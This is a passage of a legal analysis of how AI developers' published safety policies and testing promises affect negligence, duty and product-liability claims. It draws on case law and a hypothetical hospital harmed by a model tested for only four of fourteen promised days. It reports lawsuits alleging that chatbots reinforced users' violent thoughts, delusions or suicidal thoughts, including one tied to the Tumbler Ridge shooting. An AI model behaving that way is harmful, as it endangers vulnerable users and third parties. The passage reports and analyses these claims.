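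New York courts have also excluded some companies' operating rules from evidence. The judges in *Danbois v. New York* traced this practice partly to a statement in *Longacre v. Yonkers Railroad Co* (1923), a case about two unruly young boys on a trolley car.

### What the jury may conclude from a breach

Jurors who have seen a company's safety rule need instructions on how they may use it, and a Massachusetts case gives an answer that favours plaintiffs. In December 2000, Brian Gauthier, a driver for a paving company, backed his truck over a police officer directing traffic at a roadworks site. The truck's reversing alarm had been missing for weeks. No statute required an alarm on that type of truck, but the company's safety manual required one on every vehicle. Prosecutors charged the company with motor vehicle homicide, which required them to prove only ordinary negligence, though beyond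 reasonable doubt.

In *Commonwealth vs. Angelo Todesca Corporation* (2006), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the company's conviction by four votes to three. The majority held that an employee's breach of a rule his employer made to protect other people is evidence of negligence, even though the company had been free not to make the rule. The majority also thought that the officer, who had worked at such sites before, may have expected to hear an alarm because the company usually fitted them.

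The dissenters inferred the company's real policy from how it behaved. Gauthier had reported the missing alarm every day and asked for a new one, but the mechanic had none in stock, and nobody at the company had ever heard of taking a truck off the road for this reason. The dissenters concluded that the policy was to replace a broken alarm as soon as practicable and keep driving in the meantime, so Gauthier had not broken it. An AI developer that often released models before finishing its promised tests could make a similar argument, but it would be in the uncomfortable position of telling jurors that it did not mean what it had published.

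Indiana law is stricter about what judges may tell jurors about a company's own rules. Ruth Ann Wright slipped on a puddle in the outdoor garden area of a Wal-Mart. Both sides agreed that the jury could see the store manual, in which Wal-Mart told staff to put out safety cones and never leave a spill unattended, but they disagreed about whether it applied outdoors. The judge told jurors that they could consider any breach of the manual along with the other evidence, and that a breach tended to show "the degree of care recognized by Wal-Mart as ordinary care". The jury put Wright's damages at $600,000, which fell to $420,000 because it found her 30% at fault.

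In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court overturned Wright's verdict because the added sentence was wrong in two ways. First, Wal-Mart might have set rules stricter than it thought ordinary care required, or written them to attract customers with a tidy shop or to protect its merchandise. Second, even if the manual did express Wal-Mart's idea of ordinary care, the law measures a defendant against a reasonable person, not against the defendant's own opinion. The court did not object to the manual as evidence, and Wal-Mart had not challenged the instruction that jurors could consider a breach.

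The court wrote that the error might have been harmless if the manual had played a smaller part in the trial. Wright's side brought up work rules during jury selection, described the manual in the opening statement as evidence of reasonable care, and read from it again in closing.

California and Indiana disagree on this point. The Supreme Court of California relied on its own earlier decision, which admitted a railway's rule as evidence because it was relevant to the care the railway "thought appropriate". That wording is very close to the sentence the Indiana Supreme Court rejected.

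New York's approach creates a different difficulty. As the Indiana court noted, New York's highest court wrote in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. To apply this test, a judge has to decide what reasonable care requires before the jury, which normally decides that, has considered it.

### Whether the rule is enough by itself

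Larry Fulgham was driving through Kentucky in 1998 when the assembly connecting the trailer to his truck broke loose, and both overturned. FFE, the freight company that owned the trailer, had a policy of inspecting its trailers every sixty days for problems such as loose bolts and rust, although federal regulations required only an annual inspection. Fulgham and his wife claimed that FFE had not inspected this trailer properly or on time. The jury heard about the policy from FFE's director of maintenance, but the judge ended the case before the jury could decide it, because the couple had no expert testimony on what a careful company would do.

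In *FFE Transportation Services, Inc. v. Larry Fulgham and Debra Fulgham* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court agreed that the Fulghams needed an expert. It held that FFE's policy, "taken alone", did not establish how a reasonably prudent operator would inspect trailers. The trial judge had excluded the opinion of the Fulghams' safety expert on the subject. Outside the jury's presence, the expert had said that he knew of no industry standard and that sixty days was reasonable because FFE had chosen it. The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the judge should have excluded his opinion.

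The words "taken alone" in the case leave room for a plaintiff to use a policy alongside other proof. A law-firm note on JD Supra nevertheless cites the case for the broader claim that in Texas a company's policies "do not evidence the standard of care".

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, drew the same distinction in *Montgomery v. Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority*, an unpublished decision from March 2026. Rebecca Montgomery broke her hip when a Metro train stopped at a station and then jerked forward. In its written procedures, the transit authority instructed operators to announce such a movement and ask passengers to hold on. The court ruled against Montgomery because she had no expert to say whether careful operators give this warning. She argued that the trial judge had treated the procedures as inadmissible, but the appeals court said the judge had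 only found them insufficient by themselves.

How much more a plaintiff needs depends partly on what jurors already know. The D.C. Circuit noted that it had let jurors judge a jolt on a bus without expert help because most jurors have probably driven a car. In *Angelo Todesca*, the majority was willing to rely on jurors' common experience of large trucks. Few jurors have tested an AI model for misuse, so most judges will probably ask the hospital for an expert.

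The expert evidence does not always have to be precise. In 1976 Lonnie Titchnell, who was 71 and had had two strokes, went to a public clinic in Pennsylvania for a swine flu vaccination. The staff asked him only whether he was allergic to eggs, although the county's guidelines listed several more questions. He had a severe stroke by the next day. No expert at the trial stated exactly what the profession required. But three doctors criticised his care, one of them relying heavily on the guidelines, and the clinic's supervising nurse said asking a single question was "not right".

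In *Titchnell v. United States* (1982), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld an award of about $220,000. It held that the guidelines did not establish the standard of care but were still relevant evidence of normal practice in the county's clinics.

### The argument that liability penalises strict rules

A defendant that wants to keep its rule away from the jury altogether can put the case in five steps:

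1. A company may set itself a stricter rule than the law does, as FFE did with its sixty-day inspections.
2. A company may write a rule for reasons other than safety, such as keeping a shop tidy.
3. The law asks what a reasonable company would do, so the defendant's own opinion is beside the point.
4. Jurors who learn that a company broke its own rule will tend to find it negligent without asking whether the rule went beyond reasonable care.
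5. If strict rules lose lawsuits, companies will write weaker ones, and the public will be less safe.

Judges have worried for a century that using defendants' own rules against them would penalize careful defendants and discourage strict rules. The New York court in *Longacre*, as quoted in the JD Supra note, observed that an employer who regulated its employees more carefully would be "more subject" to liability. The Third Circuit warned against a result that would "unfairly penalize health care providers who strive for excellence". In *Briggs v. WMATA* (2007), which it later quoted in Montgomery's case, the D.C. Circuit described a "perverse incentive" for the transit authority to impose only minimal duties on itself.

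Treating a developer's breach of its own safety policy as evidence of negligence can be unfair. Suppose reasonable care requires eight days of testing. One developer promises fourteen days and does ten, while another promises four and does four. Only the second is negligent, but the jury in its case hears that it kept its promise, while the jury in the first developer's case hears about a broken one.

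A strict rule may exceed reasonable care, but it also shows that the company thought the precaution useful and possible. Winters pointed out in *The Evidentiary Value of Defendant's Safety Rules in a Negligence Action* (1959) that a rule can prove a precaution feasible only if it prescribes particular conduct, such as "two weeks of testing" rather than "extreme caution". He accepted that companies sometimes adopt rules that turn out to be impractical, and thought they should be free to prove it. The Supreme Court of California similarly said that an employer could tell the jury it had written a rule "from an excess of caution", and gave the example of an instruction that police officers should assume all other motorists are partially deaf.

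Although a company's safety policy is only its own opinion of what care requires, courts listen to experts' opinions on that question, and a company often knows more about its own risks than any expert who might testify against it. The California court treated the Los Angeles police as qualified experts on emergency driving. An AI developer that has tested several generations of its own models has a comparable claim to expertise, and its policy is some evidence of what it has learned.

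It is harder to say whether jurors can give a broken rule the right weight. Winters thought that if a judge read out a speed limit without explanation, jurors would assume that anyone who broke it was liable, but that they could weigh it sensibly if the judge explained that it was an expert's opinion and not an absolute standard. The Springfield drowning case does not test this, because the trial judge refused the limiting instruction the city proposed. I expect an instruction to help, though probably less when the plaintiff's lawyer mentions the rule to almost every witness, as happened in that trial.

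That leaves the prediction about weaker rules. The California court answered that safety rules control what employees do, so they almost certainly reduce an employer's total liability. A simple calculation shows when this holds. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a $50 million accident from 10% to 6%. Because jurors may hear about a breach, it also raises the company's chance of losing the resulting lawsuit from 40% to 55%. The expected cost of liability each year is then:

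Without the rule: 0.10 × 0.40 × $50 million = $2 million

With the rule: 0.06 × 0.55 × $50 million = $1.65 million

The company is still better off with the rule, leaving aside the cost of following it. Its chance of losing a lawsuit would have to rise above two-thirds before the rule increased its liability. But a rule that staff ignore leaves the company worse off, because it prevents no accidents and still gives plaintiffs evidence. Liability therefore mainly discourages rules that a company does not expect to follow, and the public loses little protection without them.

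Having no safety rules can also expose a company to negligence claims. Winters cites decisions in which courts let plaintiffs argue that a company running a complex and dangerous operation was negligent because it failed to make or enforce safety rules.

The California court's answer is less convincing for published policies. A developer can keep a strict internal rule, which prevents accidents, and publish a vaguer one. A plaintiff may still obtain the internal rule in discovery, but researchers, customers and the press would know less about how the company tests its models. So the fear of liability could make companies less open even if it did not make them less careful. (Liability may also discourage companies from investigating and recording risks, which is a separate problem.)

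The judges in *Dillenbeck*, *Titchnell* and *Wright* all made predictions about rule-writing, but none cited data on what companies did after such a ruling. The history of AI policies offers only weak evidence. California's highest court had allowed a company's safety rule to be used against it by 1950, and Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, published detailed policies anyway. That suggests the risk doesn't stop companies from writing rules, but it doesn't show how strict the rules would have been without it. The same risk could explain why several developers weakened their pledges to pause, but competition explains that at least as well.

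### The hospital's case in three states

The hospital's promise-based argument would fare differently in California, Indiana and Texas:

| | California | Indiana | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the jury see the promise? | Yes | Yes | Probably, but the developer has more room to object |
| What may the hospital argue from the breach? | That it is evidence of negligence, and that the promise is evidence of what due care requires | That jurors may weigh it with everything else, but not that it shows the developer's idea of ordinary care | That it supports an expert's opinion |
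| Does the hospital need other proof of the standard? | *Dillenbeck* does not say so, but it would be unwise to go without | Yes | Yes, from an expert |

In California, much would depend on who decided to stop after four days. If the release team ignored the policy, the hospital could use both reasons in *Dillenbeck*, that the promise shows what careful testing involves and that the staff were careless to disobey it. If the chief executive approved the shorter test, nobody disobeyed an employer, so the hospital would have to rely on the first reason and argue that the promise was an informed judgment about testing. The developer would reply that two weeks was overly cautious. The internal memo may show who made the choice and whether they thought the remaining ten days were unnecessary.

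An Indiana developer could argue that it promised outside review to reassure customers and investors, not because ordinary care required it, just as a shop might mop its floor to look nice. This argument follows directly from *Wright*, but a developer might hesitate to tell jurors that its safety policy was partly marketing. The hospital's lawyers should avoid building the whole case around the policy, and they should check every sentence of the jury instructions they propose, since a verdict won with a bad instruction may not survive an appeal.

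In Texas, the hospital could lose before the jury decides anything. An expert who says two weeks is reasonable because the developer promised two weeks would repeat the weakness in the Fulghams' case. A better expert would explain how long it usually takes to find serious weaknesses in a model and what outside reviewers tend to catch. The trial judge in *Fulgham* also wanted a standard that was at least prevalent in the industry, which would be a problem for the hospital because AI developers' practices vary so much. The developer might also try to exclude the policy from evidence. The JD Supra note lists Texas decisions that upheld such exclusions and one, later vacated, that let an expert draw on a company's internal reports.

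California matters most at present because many of the suits against OpenAI are part of a coordinated proceeding there, in which one judge handles cases that share questions of fact or law. A single ruling on whether jurors may see a safety policy or the Model Spec could therefore affect many plaintiffs, and the judge would start from *Dillenbeck*. OpenAI could still argue that a particular document is too general or deals with a different kind of harm, since the court in that case allowed judges to exclude rules that are irrelevant to the facts. If a case goes to federal court instead, the judge applies the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide what the jury sees, but usually still uses state law to define negligence.

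### When a company followed its own rule

If the developer had promised only four days of testing and had done exactly that, it would want the jury to know. The Massachusetts Guide to Evidence's *Section 414. Industry and safety standards* (2025) provides that "either party" in a civil case may offer safety rules as evidence of appropriate care. The developer would still need a witness or test records to prove it had kept its promise, and it might face a hearsay objection if it offered the policy to show that four days was enough.

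Following its own policy helps a company most against a claim that an employee was careless. If the release team ran every test on the list, the hospital cannot say that the team ignored its instructions, but it can still argue that the list was too short. The Third Circuit wrote that if a clinic's procedures fall below the professional standard, "rigid conformity" to them is not a defense. The Indiana Supreme Court likewise said that a company that honestly believes it is acting reasonably is still liable if its conduct is unreasonable.

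A company's own rule is also weaker evidence for the defence than industry custom, because no developer can create a custom by itself. A developer can quickly write a four-day rule, perhaps because it wants to release the model in a week. A jury would have more reason to respect the rule if the developer explained why it chose four days, ideally with test results from earlier models.

Issuing a good safety rule isn't sufficient care if nobody enforces it. In *King v. Interborough Rapid Transit Co* (1922), the New York Court of Appeals held that a transit company had to take reasonable care to prevent violations of its safety rules, and could not rely on "moral suasion merely". It rejected a lower court's view that issuing the rules was enough unless there was evidence that staff habitually disregarded them. An AI developer that cites its policy in its defence should therefore expect questions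 about who checks that staff follow it, and whether anyone can stop a release if they haven't.

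## Whether a published policy can create a new duty

A broken promise about testing may help prove breach, but the hospital must also show that the developer owed a duty of care to parties in the hospital's position. A judge decides whether that duty existed, often before either side has gathered much evidence.

Duty is usually easy to establish when a company's own activity injures someone. It is harder to establish when a criminal injures someone, because American companies generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals. The main exceptions are companies that have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, or that helped create the danger.

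Judge Benjamin Cardozo drew a similar line in *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928). A water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants, and a warehouse burned down, allegedly because the company provided too little water pressure. New York's highest court held that the company owed the warehouse's owner no duty. Cardozo asked whether a defendant had "launched a force or instrument of harm" or had merely failed to do good. The hospital would argue that the developer launched such an instrument when it released the model, while the developer would argue that, like the water company, it only failed to prevent harm from another source.

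In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used a role-playing chatbot. According to Fathom, an AI policy group, the court let a negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the developers knew of the product's risks and created a foreseeable danger by releasing it. This reasoning does not depend on any policy, but a court might refuse to extend it to the hospital, which, unlike Garcia's son, did not use the product. The hospital would then need another source of duty, and it could argue that the developer took on a duty by publishing its policy.

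### The conditions for a voluntary undertaking

A voluntary undertaking is a service that someone takes on without being obliged to, and it can bring a duty to perform the service with care. The Restatement (Second) of Torts contains two versions of the rule. Section 323 protects the person who receives the service. Section 324A protects third parties, so the hospital would rely on that one. It would have to prove that:

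- the developer undertook to provide a service to someone else, whether or not for payment
- the developer should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect third parties or their property
- the developer did not perform the service with reasonable care, and physical harm resulted
- the failure increased the risk of harm, or the developer had taken over a duty that the recipient of the service owed to the third party, or the harm happened because the recipient or the third party relied on the service

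The developer can dispute each condition. It can argue that testing its own product for its own purposes is not a service to anyone else. The hospital would answer that the developer tests partly on behalf of the businesses that build on its model and cannot easily test it themselves. The physical harm requirement covers property damage but not lost revenue alone.

Courts often interpret increased risk narrowly. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), a man injured at an intersection sued private companies that had not yet installed the traffic lights they were supposed to put there. The Supreme Court of California held that the companies had not increased the risk, because the delay left the intersection as it was. The court compared the risk with what it would have been if nobody had promised traffic lights, rather than if the lights had been working.

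A duty can pass from one company to another. For example, an employer owes its workers a reasonably safe workplace. If it hires a safety firm to inspect its machines, and the firm takes over that duty and performs it badly, an injured worker may be able to sue the firm, even if the worker didn't know the firm existed.

The US Supreme Court explained how reliance can create a duty in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), after a tug ran aground near a lighthouse whose light had gone out. The Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but once it did, and sailors came to depend on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working or warn them that it was out. The sailors relied on the light itself, so they did not need to have read any Coast Guard policy.

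### Whether a promise is enough

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) expressly leaves open whether a promise counts as an undertaking if the promisor never starts to carry it out. Under the Restatement (Third), which is more favourable to plaintiffs, such a promise can count if someone relies on it. Under either version, a bare promise does not create a duty if nobody relied on it and it left nobody in more danger.

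The developer in the hospital case began its testing and stopped after four days, so the hospital could argue that the developer did more than make a promise. The claim is weaker for the outside review, which the developer never began. The parties would also dispute what the developer undertook to do, since its duty extends no further than that. The developer would say that it undertook four days of testing and carried them out properly. The hospital would say that the published policy defines the undertaking, and that the developer abandoned it after four days.

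### Seed approvals and factory inspections

In two well-known American cases, plaintiffs tried to base a duty on an industry policy or a corporate code, and both attempts failed.

Syngenta, a seed company, sold corn with a genetic trait, MIR 162, before China had approved it. The trait spread through the American corn supply, and China turned shipments away. Farmers who had not used Syngenta's corn sued over the fall in prices. Seed industry policy was that companies should obtain approval in major export markets before launching a new trait. In *In re Syngenta AG MIR 162 Corn Litigation* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas granted Syngenta summary judgment on any negligence claim based on a voluntary undertaking, so the farmers could not take that theory to trial. An obvious difficulty for them was that sections 323 and 324A cover physical harm, and their loss was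 financial.

The farmers still had an ordinary negligence claim about how Syngenta had brought the seed to market, and in June 2017 a jury awarded Kansas farmers almost $218 million on it. They did not need the policy to create a duty. A plaintiff in that position can still offer an industry policy as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to use AI standards in much the same way. They think courts are unlikely to treat the standards as "duty-defining baselines" and more likely to let experts rely on them when discussing what precautions were feasible.

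*Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009) involved a promise to inspect. Employees of Wal-Mart's suppliers in countries including China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua said that Wal-Mart had not monitored their factories properly. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, their claims relied mainly on a code of conduct, included in Wal-Mart's supply contracts, that set basic labour standards. Wal-Mart had written in the code, under a heading about its right of inspection, that it or its agent would take steps such as visiting factories.

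The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, so the workers lost even with their allegations assumed to be true. According to a note by the law firm Littler, the court held that a contractual right to monitor suppliers created no duty to the suppliers' employees, and rejected negligent undertaking along with three other negligence theories. Adams Drafting's *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language*, a blog post on contract wording, quotes a summary saying that Wal-Mart had no duty to police compliance because it had not undertaken to do so.

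An AI developer could cite the Wal-Mart case to argue that even a statement that it "will" do something may only reserve a right to do it. That argument would be strongest for clauses about monitoring customers, such as a statement that the developer will review accounts for misuse. It would be weaker for a promise to test a model before release, because a developer doesn't need to reserve a right to test its own product. Wal-Mart was also less directly connected to the danger, since other companies ran the factories, whereas an AI developer builds and releases the model itself.

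### Group policies in English law

English courts have given more weight to what a company publishes about itself. In *Vedanta Resources PLC v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued Vedanta, a British company, and the subsidiary that ran its copper mine, alleging that the mine had polluted their water. The UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the claim against Vedanta was arguable, which would help determine whether English courts could hear the case. Vedanta argued that a parent company does not acquire a duty to its subsidiary's neighbours just by issuing group-wide policies.

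Lord Briggs, writing for the court, refused to accept this as a general rule. Group guidelines might contain errors that cause harm when a subsidiary follows them. A parent might also take on a duty by training and supervising the subsidiary's staff to make sure they follow its policies. A parent that claims in published material to supervise its subsidiaries might owe a duty even if it does not supervise them, because its failure to act could be "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken".

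That last possibility is the most interesting for AI policies, because Lord Briggs did not say that the villagers had to have read or relied on the material. An American court applying section 324A would require reliance, increased risk or a duty taken over from someone else.

The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell Plc* (2021), where communities in the Niger Delta sued over oil leaks from pipelines that Shell's Nigerian subsidiary operated. The Court of Appeal had found no arguable claim against the parent. The Supreme Court reversed, partly because the lower courts had tried to settle factual disputes before Shell had disclosed its internal documents. It also rejected the view that group-wide policies can never create a duty by themselves.

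*Vedanta* and *Okpabi* established only that the claims against the parent companies were arguable, and Vedanta settled its case in 2021 without admitting liability. Both cases concerned people living near a particular mine or pipeline, while an AI developer's policy could concern anyone a user might attack. An English judge might be reluctant to let a general statement on a website create a duty to so many people. The decisions would be most useful against an AI company whose parent writes the safety policy and whose subsidiary releases the model.

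### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada may produce an early ruling on whether an AI developer owes a duty to strangers. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. The company has said it considered alerting the police but did not, as The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reported in March.

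*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson, a law firm that has brought other claims against OpenAI, quotes the company's threshold for contacting police as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI said the activity on the account did not meet that threshold. It also told a newspaper that referring users to police too often could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced.

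A complaint alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. OpenAI responds that its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning". British Columbia, which sued separately in October, alleges that company leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Before the province sued, thirty new plaintiffs had brought the litigation to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

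In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the American cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). That argument became harder to make when the province itself sued in California. OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the claims by arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It filed that motion weeks before a less redacted version of it became public on 7 December, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

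Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies in the motion that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". California psychotherapists have such a duty under *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the state's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. The duty comes from the relationship between therapist and patient, whether or not the clinic has a policy. OpenAI says it has no comparable relationship with its users.

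By 8 December 2026, no court had decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal all of the chat logs, but that ruling concerned public access. If she applies British Columbia law to the claims, the American Restatements will not control the outcome. Canadian courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the parties' relationship was close enough to justify a duty, and they may consider what the defendant represented and who relied on it.

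Under section 324A, the victims would have a hard time basing a duty on the referral rule alone. OpenAI also reviewed and banned the account, but by not calling the police, it left the town in about the same danger as if it had never reviewed any accounts. To show reliance, the victims would need evidence that the police, the school or the family did less because they expected OpenAI to report threats. Even if the rule created a duty, its wording could limit that duty to imminent and credible risks. The victims would then have to show that OpenAI applied its threshold carelessly. The alleged staff recommendations would help, although an employee might recommend calling the police out of caution, without believing that the threshold was met.

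The worry about penalising careful companies applies here too, since a company that never looked for dangerous users would be safer in court than one that looked and sometimes called the police. OpenAI's concern about distress also has some merit, because a broad duty to report violent conversations would send officers to the homes of many people who were never going to hurt anyone. But it is a much weaker argument against requiring a company to apply its own threshold carefully.

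The plaintiffs also have a theory that does not depend on the referral rule. One complaint, quoted by Michigan Public (2026), alleges that OpenAI built its GPT-4o model to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". If that is true, OpenAI helped create the danger and was more than a bystander who failed to call the police. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers could matter to a jury, but they should matter less now, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss normally assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. In her sealing order, Corley called ChatGPT's responses to Van Rootselaar "a central issue in these cases", which suggests that she thinks the litigation is about more than OpenAI's failure to call the police.

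OpenAI is making a similar argument in Florida, where a woman has sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the plan and had no duty to warn anyone. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no way of knowing about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's plan, because it had banned the shooter's account eight months before the shooting.

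### What could replace the hospital's reliance

The hospital had probably never read the developer's policy, so it cannot claim to have relied on it. Under section 324A, however, the hospital can base its claim on the reliance of whoever received the service. Customers and investors who did read the policy may have separate claims over misleading statements.

Suppose a cloud company offers the developer's model to its own customers. It normally tests models for misuse first, but skipped the tests this time because the developer had promised two weeks of testing and an outside review. The hospital could argue that the developer's testing was a service to the cloud company, that the cloud company relied on it, and that the attack happened as a result. To prove this reliance, the hospital would want emails in which the cloud company's staff mention the policy as a reason for skipping their own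 tests. It would also have to show that those tests would probably have exposed the weakness, which adds another step to an already difficult causation argument.

The hospital's case would be stronger if the cloud company had agreed to protect the hospital's systems from attacks launched through the cloud service, and had left model testing to the developer. The hospital could then argue that the developer took over part of a duty the cloud company already owed the hospital, and it would not have to prove that anyone relied on the policy. But few victims of an AI-assisted attack will have such a contract with the company that hosted the model.

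Without such an intermediary, the hospital has to show increased risk, and the result depends on which baseline the court uses. Suppose the chance of the attack was 18% with no testing, 15% after four days of testing, and 5% after all the promised steps. The hospital would argue that the developer made the attack 10 percentage points more likely by breaking its promise. A court that followed *Paz* would instead compare the 15% with the 18% and conclude that four days of testing had left the hospital slightly safer than no testing would have.

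The hospital could object that the 18% is unrealistic because the developer would never have released a completely untested model. The right comparison would then be with no release, in which case the risk from this model would have been zero. But this objection is about the release rather than the promise, so it depends on the ordinary duty of a company that releases a dangerous product. The hospital would do better to argue that duty first and rely on the undertaking only if the judge sees the developer as a bystander to someone else's crime.

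## How safety standards bear on product defects

The hospital can also sue over the model itself. In most American states, a company that sells a defective product is strictly liable for the harm the product does to people and property, meaning the company must pay even if it was careful. Jurors in a strict liability case therefore judge the model, rather than what the developer did before the release, which is what they judge in a negligence case.

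The developer's broken promise is less useful to the hospital in a defect claim, because a skipped test is not itself a defect. A model that staff tested for only four days may still be safe. The hospital has to show what was wrong with the model, and the missing tests matter only if they would have revealed it. The developer also can't win just by proving that it followed every step of its policy, since a model tested for two months may still be dangerous.

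The hospital neither bought nor used the model, but that rarely bars a strict liability claim. The Supreme Court of California extended strict liability to injured bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), and most other states follow the same rule.

### Types of defect and the tests for them

The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998) divides defects into three types:

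- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. An example is a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack.
- A product has a design defect if the plan itself is unsafe, so that every unit shares the fault.
- A product has a warning defect if it is unsafe because the maker did not give reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

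A warning claim would do little for the hospital, since the attacker would have ignored a warning and the hospital would never have seen it. A design claim fits the facts better, and courts use two main tests for such claims. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, jurors weigh the design's dangers against its benefits and consider the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Many states also require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The hospital might propose the same model with a stronger filter on requests for help with cyberattacks.

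California lets plaintiffs use either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), the state's highest court also held that under the risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the court limited the consumer-expectation test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. Most jurors could judge whether a chatbot should encourage a child to self-harm, but few know how hard it should be to trick a model into helping a hacker, so the hospital should prepare for the risk-utility test.

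That test resembles negligence because both compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Courts disagree about how similar the two are, which explains much of their disagreement over safety standards.

### Whether an AI system is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, and American judges developed it for physical ones. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product. An AI model that explains how to attack a hospital looks like the book, but one that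 carries out the attack on a user's instructions looks more like a faulty tool.

The leading decision on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the Florida case about a teenager's suicide. Judge Anne Conway treated the chatbot app as a product where the mother's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design faults included failing to check users' ages, giving users no way to report problems, and programming the characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway relied partly on an earlier Florida ruling about a Lyft driver whose app had allegedly distracted him before a crash. The injured person there blamed the way the app worked, not the information in it.

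Conway also let the mother pursue claims against Google as a component manufacturer, because Google had allegedly supplied technology for the app and helped integrate it. Frontier developers often sell models that other companies build into their products, so this part of the ruling could affect them as much as the part about chatbots.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas "illusory", because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He thinks product liability should cover only physical goods, and worries that the component ruling could make a model's developer strictly liable for whatever others build with it. The hospital's claim shows why that line is hard to draw, because the filter's purpose is to stop the model from giving certain answers, even though its absence sounds like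 a design fault. Still, the developer chooses, builds and tests the filter much as a carmaker does a seat belt, and a judge who accepts *Garcia* could reasonably focus on that choice.

*Garcia* is weak authority. Conway was only deciding whether to dismiss the case, and in July 2025 she declined to let the defendants appeal early. According to scenarica's newsletter post *The Warning Label*, the parties then settled as part of a group of settlements across four states, before an appeals court could review the ruling.

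The question remains open in the suits that followed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts. The coordination order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), paused challenges to the complaints, postponing any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge in San Francisco let a suit by the estate of a man who killed his mother continue alongside a state case, but that ruling concerned the overlap between the lawsuits, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

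In asking a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In a San Jose suit over a suicide, Google argued that chatbots' "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

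Decisions about other software give plaintiffs some encouragement. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the federal court handling more than 2,200 social media cases looks at what a feature does, not whether it is tangible. In a case against the betting company DraftKings, an Illinois federal judge wrote that the status of software and AI "must be treated thoughtfully". Berbari and Laws quote this as a sign that courts are starting to adapt.

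A plaintiff can also claim that a design was negligent without proving that the thing designed is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a March 2026 verdict in which a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The hospital should therefore plead negligent design as well as strict liability, so that its case survives if the judge decides that the model is a service.

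### Whether jurors hear that a product met a standard

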